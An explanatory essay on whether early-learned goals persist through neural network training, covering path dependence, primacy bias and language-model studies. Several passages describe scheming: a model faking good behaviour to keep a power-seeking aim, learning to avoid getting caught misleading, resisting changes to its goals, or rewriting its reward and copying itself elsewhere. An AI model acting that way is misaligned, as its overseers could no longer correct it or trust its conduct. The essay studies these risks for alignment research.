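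The gradient ∇*L* points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the update moves the parameters the opposite way. Apart from random variation between batches of data, gradient descent never raises the loss now in order to lower it later. A learner that always plays the slot machine with the highest average is greedy in a different way, because it has no evidence about the machine it neglects, whereas gradient descent can miss a better solution even when the data contain everything needed to find it.

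A small example shows how an early habit can slow later learning. Suppose a network that judges whether answers are correct can detect a confident tone from the start, but can check the reasoning only later. In the training data, tone gives the right verdict 95% of the time and the reasoning always does. The network scores each feature as +1 (correct) or −1 (incorrect), multiplies it by a learned weight, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function, which the Bradley–Terry model applies to differences in score.

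While tone is the only input, its weight rises to 2.94, which makes the network 95% confident in each verdict. When the second input becomes available, its weight starts at 0 and initially rises by 0.095 per unit of time, compared with 0.5 in a network that had learned nothing about tone. The rise is slower because most verdicts are already right, which leaves less error to drive the change.

The weight on reasoning keeps rising and overtakes the weight on tone after about 39 units of time. From then on, the network judges every training example correctly. If tone were misleading in only 0.5% of the examples, overtaking would take about 630 units. If tone were never misleading in training, both weights would rise at the same rate and the weight on tone would always stay larger, so the network would follow tone whenever the two disagreed in later use.

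Only the last case resembles lock-in, and it depends on having no training example that separates a confident answer from a correct one. In the first case, the weight on tone falls to about 1.47 and stays there, so reasoning outweighs the early habit without erasing it. A weight on one feature is far simpler than a goal, but the example shows that learning something first doesn't by itself make it permanent.

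The second step of the argument is also uncertain, because the intended goal may be among the first things a network learns. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith points out that training rewards the intended goal by definition. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins may first learn to collect round golden things, and would then need only a small correction to reach the intended goal.

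*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on how reward shapes what an AI system wants, gives less reason for hope. It compares the aim of not misleading people with the aim of not getting caught misleading them. A network may learn the second aim first, because people react visibly when they notice that someone has misled them. In that case the network would learn the wrong aim from its first update, and stopping training early wouldn't help.

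### Behaviour that selects its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the network's behaviour determines which experiences it learns from. Suppose the boat in *CoastRunners* happens to pick up points by circling in a lagoon early in training. The reward makes circling more likely, so the boat reaches the finish line less often and is rewarded less often for finishing.

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and doesn't automatically make the agent care about reward. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the robot's tendency to recognise and pick up rubbish. The robot hasn't earned reward by thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to seize the button.

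The essay predicts that an agent will first settle on a goal that correlated with reward in its past. An intelligent agent that cares about clearing rubbish could then foresee that pressing its reward button would make it care about the button and leave the rubbish uncleared, so it would not press it. The proofs that a learner reaches the best policy don't rule this out, because they require the learner to keep trying every action. An agent may never try some actions, just as a person can go a lifetime without trying cocaine, however rewarding it would be.

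The essay treats this as an opportunity, since developers could use early rewards to build good motives. It also concedes that some agents may come to value reward itself. It doesn't analyse training that starts from a language model already trained on text.

In the boat example, however, if finishing earns more reward than circling and the boat still finishes occasionally, training favours shorter circles and then none. The circling persists only if the boat almost never finishes, which is the earlier problem of a rare excellent answer. A system trained on many varied tasks that require unusual solutions would be less likely to miss the better behaviour for so long.

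### Different routes to the same network

The third step assumes that what a network learns first affects what it finally becomes. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* calls this *path dependence* and defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. The post describes two extremes, using "circuit" for a part of a network that does a particular job:

| | Maximum path dependence | Minimum path dependence |
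|---|---|---|
| Circuits learned early | Survive to the end | Later circuits often replace them |
| Separate training runs | Produce different models | Produce much the same model |
| Main properties late in training | Stay roughly constant | Often change drastically |
| A check halfway through | Predicts the final model well | Can be badly misleading |

Early features can leave little gradient for alternatives, as tone did for reasoning, and this would favour strong path dependence. But a network sometimes reorganises suddenly late in training, for example when it stops relying on memorised examples and begins to apply a general rule, and this can wipe out early circuits. A network also has so many parameters that training may find a gradual route between two solutions that look quite different.

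The post takes no firm position, and readers' comments on it offer evidence both ways. Language models of many sizes suddenly develop *induction heads*, circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, at around the same point in training, which suggests weak path dependence. However, reinforcement learning often gives quite different results when only the random seed changes, and pretraining can make some networks slower to adapt to new data. One reader suggested that path dependence varies between training methods, so developers could choose a method partly on that basis.

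Repeating a training run with new seeds can't show that early goals disappear. If every run learned the same crude goal first and kept it to the end, the final models would all be alike even though the early goal had persisted. To show that an early goal disappears, researchers need to follow the same network through training.

#### When the route wouldn't matter

Carlsmith discusses the possibility that training favours one kind of final model so strongly that it produces that kind from any starting point. With so many parameters to adjust, he suggests, gradient descent might "find a way". Suppose a model first acquires a long-term aim of gaining power and behaves well only to protect that aim. It must use some of its computation on this strategy, whereas a model that seeks only reward on the current task doesn't. The second kind would be slightly more efficient, so continued training might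 gradually turn the first kind into the second.

If early goals don't persist, that isn't necessarily reassuring, because good goals disappear along with bad ones. Carlsmith notes that a long-term goal might also be simpler to represent, and training could then turn a reward-seeking model into a scheming one.

He sets this possibility aside while he examines the path that training takes, and observes that people who discuss scheming often assume, without saying so, that a schemer appears early and then locks itself in. He thinks the claim that a model would happen to acquire an ambitious long-term goal is one of the weaker parts of the standard story. Developers could also train against such goals before the model understands that it is in training. But they might not think of every goal they need to discourage, and a model that has read much of the internet may understand its situation almost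 from the start.

Because gradient descent changes a network in small steps, it may also fail to reach a goal that would earn more reward. Suppose a model wants gold coins within the current task, and we worry that training will make it want gold coins for all time. Gradient descent can produce this change only if tiny movements towards the new goal already improve the score. Slightly lengthening the model's time horizon may bring no benefit until the model also starts to plan around its training. Carlsmith finds this a fairly strong objection to the idea that training would create a scheming goal because scheming earns more reward, though he doesn't rule out a gradual route.

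### Correcting a goal by acting on it

The fourth step works best if learning stops when training ends. An agent that keeps learning while it acts will usually correct a misplaced goal. Suppose a household robot trains in a home where all the cups are red, and it learns to fetch red things. In a new home, it brings its owner a red shoe and gets no reward, so the next update weakens its tendency to fetch things because they are red. Like the customer who kept returning to the overrated café, the robot gets evidence against its mistaken goal by pursuing it.

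There are two important exceptions. The first is an action the agent can't undo. If the robot's misplaced goal leads it to rewrite its own reward or copy itself to another computer, the correction may come too late.

The second exception is deliberate avoidance. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* compares it to a person who never smokes because they don't want to become addicted. The person may correctly expect to enjoy smoking, and avoids it for that reason. An agent could likewise avoid situations that would change what it wants. As with the hot stove, the corrective experience never occurs, but here the agent hasn't underestimated anything. Developers would welcome this avoidance if the agent's existing goals were good.

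According to the essay, capable agents are very likely by default to try to prevent changes to their goals, for reasons like those of the learners that judged each update by their current estimates. But the essay doesn't treat this as inevitable, because people often accept that their desires will change with age and see this as growing wiser.

Some mistakes may survive even repeated exposure to evidence against them. The essay gives the example of a person whose fear of spiders is so strong that just thinking of one sets off the body's alarm. If the brain also learns from that alarm, each harmless spider seems to confirm the fear, because the person's own prediction has replaced the evidence. The person might then learn nothing from thousands of encounters, and recovery could require carefully planned exposure.

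#### Too little shaping or too much

The essay is about a hypothetical future agent with two learning processes, one that improves its picture of the world and one that corrects its desires to fit the reward. The more the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward as the developers wrote it, including any faults, and the more likely the agent is to exploit those faults. If the reward includes human approval, for instance, a sufficiently capable agent might force people to approve.

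Switching off the second process would prevent this but would preserve whatever the agent wanted at the time. One problem is path dependence, because those desires depend on what the agent happened to learn early. The essay considers this the lesser danger because researchers could still make some guesses about the result.

The major danger is that a preserved desire may stop making sense. Suppose developers make "human flourishing" an agent's fixed goal. The agent understands flourishing through a loose set of associations, and new technology could create situations that match some of them and violate others. A person in such a case would consult their own feelings, but the agent has only those associations. It could therefore keep the goal but come to interpret it in a way its developers never intended.

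The essay suggests that human compassion avoids both dangers by updating selectively. People learn it mainly when other people are physically present, and they don't unlearn it by harming someone far away without consequences. Developers might similarly allow updates in some situations and block them in others, though the essay offers no method. The essay also distinguishes its hypothetical agent, which has separate desires, from today's language models, where the difference between a desire and a habit is much less clear.

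### Networks that learn too much from early data

A direct test of persistence would give a network a goal early, stop rewarding that goal, continue training, and check whether the network still pursues it competently in new situations. Experiments on early learning have mostly measured narrower effects. For example, *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learn too much from their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones.

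Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one condition, they collected 100 data points, updated the networks 100,000 times on those points alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of experience.

In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the agent had failed to collect useful data. They made the agent perform nine updates per step, which made it learn poorly, and then gave all its stored experience to a freshly initialised copy. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. In another case, an agent made no progress on a balancing task even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its stored attempts.

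These agents had the evidence, but their networks could no longer learn from it, so they weren't locked in under the definition used for bandits. Forcing them to try more actions would only add more data they couldn't use.

The remedy was to reset part of the network to random values at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. For one algorithm this meant the last of five layers, and for another it meant the entire network. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, with each method at its best settings:

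| Algorithm | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Simulated robots, seen through images | 569 | 762 |

The uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap, but the other two improvements are clearer. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates on each piece of experience. On tasks where early overfitting wasn't a problem, resets caused only a brief drop in performance. Deleting the stored experience as well made results much worse, since the reset layers then had little to learn from.

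All of these results measure how well an agent performs its task. The robot that trained 100,000 times on its first moments ran badly, but nothing indicates that it was skilfully pursuing another goal. An agent whose early goal had persisted would still be competent and would use that competence for the wrong end. Resetting layers might also erase such a goal, but these experiments don't test that.

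### The order of training in language models

Experiments on language models test more directly whether early goals persist, because they measure what a model tends to say or refuse. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how models' opinions changed during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and continues with training on human preferences.

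Bhatia and colleagues put 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When one Llama model trained on real conversations with ChatGPT, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all in the first 9% of the training steps. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on an artificial set of instructions instead.

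Later preference training usually changed these stances much less. The researchers call the changes minimal, which is a slight overstatement, since one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points.

Bhatia and colleagues also found out why the stances tended to last. In the two standard preference data sets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar views and differed in style. They then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With this stronger signal, direct preference optimisation greatly amplified stances the model already leaned towards and moved it partway towards stances it had rarely taken. PPO hardly changed its stances on immigration, probably because of the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

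The stances therefore lasted mainly because later training put little pressure on the models to change them, or explicitly penalised change. Fine-tuning had quickly replaced the stances from pretraining, which is evidence against the idea that the earliest stances persist. A stance is only an opinion expressed in an answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model would act to achieve a goal.

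Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. Researchers compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with the released versions, and found very close scores on safety evaluations. Google DeepMind cautions that the result may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison shows that later training left these properties mostly unchanged, but it doesn't show that a reward aimed at changing them would have failed.

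#### Last instead of first

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, isolated the effect of order more carefully. They made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters, which had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, or harmful requests with unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. Finally, they fine-tuned all six copies in the same way.

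After fine-tuning, the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. After identical preference training, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. A similar difference appeared when the researchers trained the two copies with GRPO to find greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety.

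A model can therefore carry an effect of earlier training that ordinary tests don't detect, which is a form of path dependence. But models kept this protection only when the safety text was the last thing they were trained on before fine-tuning. The effect also fell almost to zero when the 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of the model's earlier training text. Lu and colleagues measured how far the models' refusal rates fell, mostly by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so the result is weak evidence about goals.

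Starting safety training earlier doesn't consistently help either. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text from the beginning, after 20% of training, or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models straight after pretraining. Starting from the beginning worked best with a sampling method that discards answers the model itself identifies as harmful.

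Starting earlier also meant using more safety data, so the experiment doesn't separate timing from quantity. The extra data would tend to favour the earliest start, so it is more informative that this start didn't do best under ordinary sampling. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) nevertheless cites the work by Sam and colleagues as evidence that earlier interventions produce more robust models. It suggests that such effects might resemble critical periods in vision, the stages when the visual system needs the right input to develop normally. The experiment's results only partly support that comparison.

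The order of training data often has little effect on a model's abilities. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with several planned orders and found differences on only a few points of grammar. For example, one planned order led to scores about 14 points below random order on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most three". This fits the view that different training paths lead to similar networks, but the same may not be true of a model's goals.

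A network can also retain information about the order of its training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned models on six datasets in sequence, then trained a simple classifier on their activations. For one Llama model, the classifier could tell the first dataset from the last with about 85% accuracy. When the researchers mixed all six datasets together from the start, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. However, the classifier only detects that the information is present, and it may not affect what the model tries to do.
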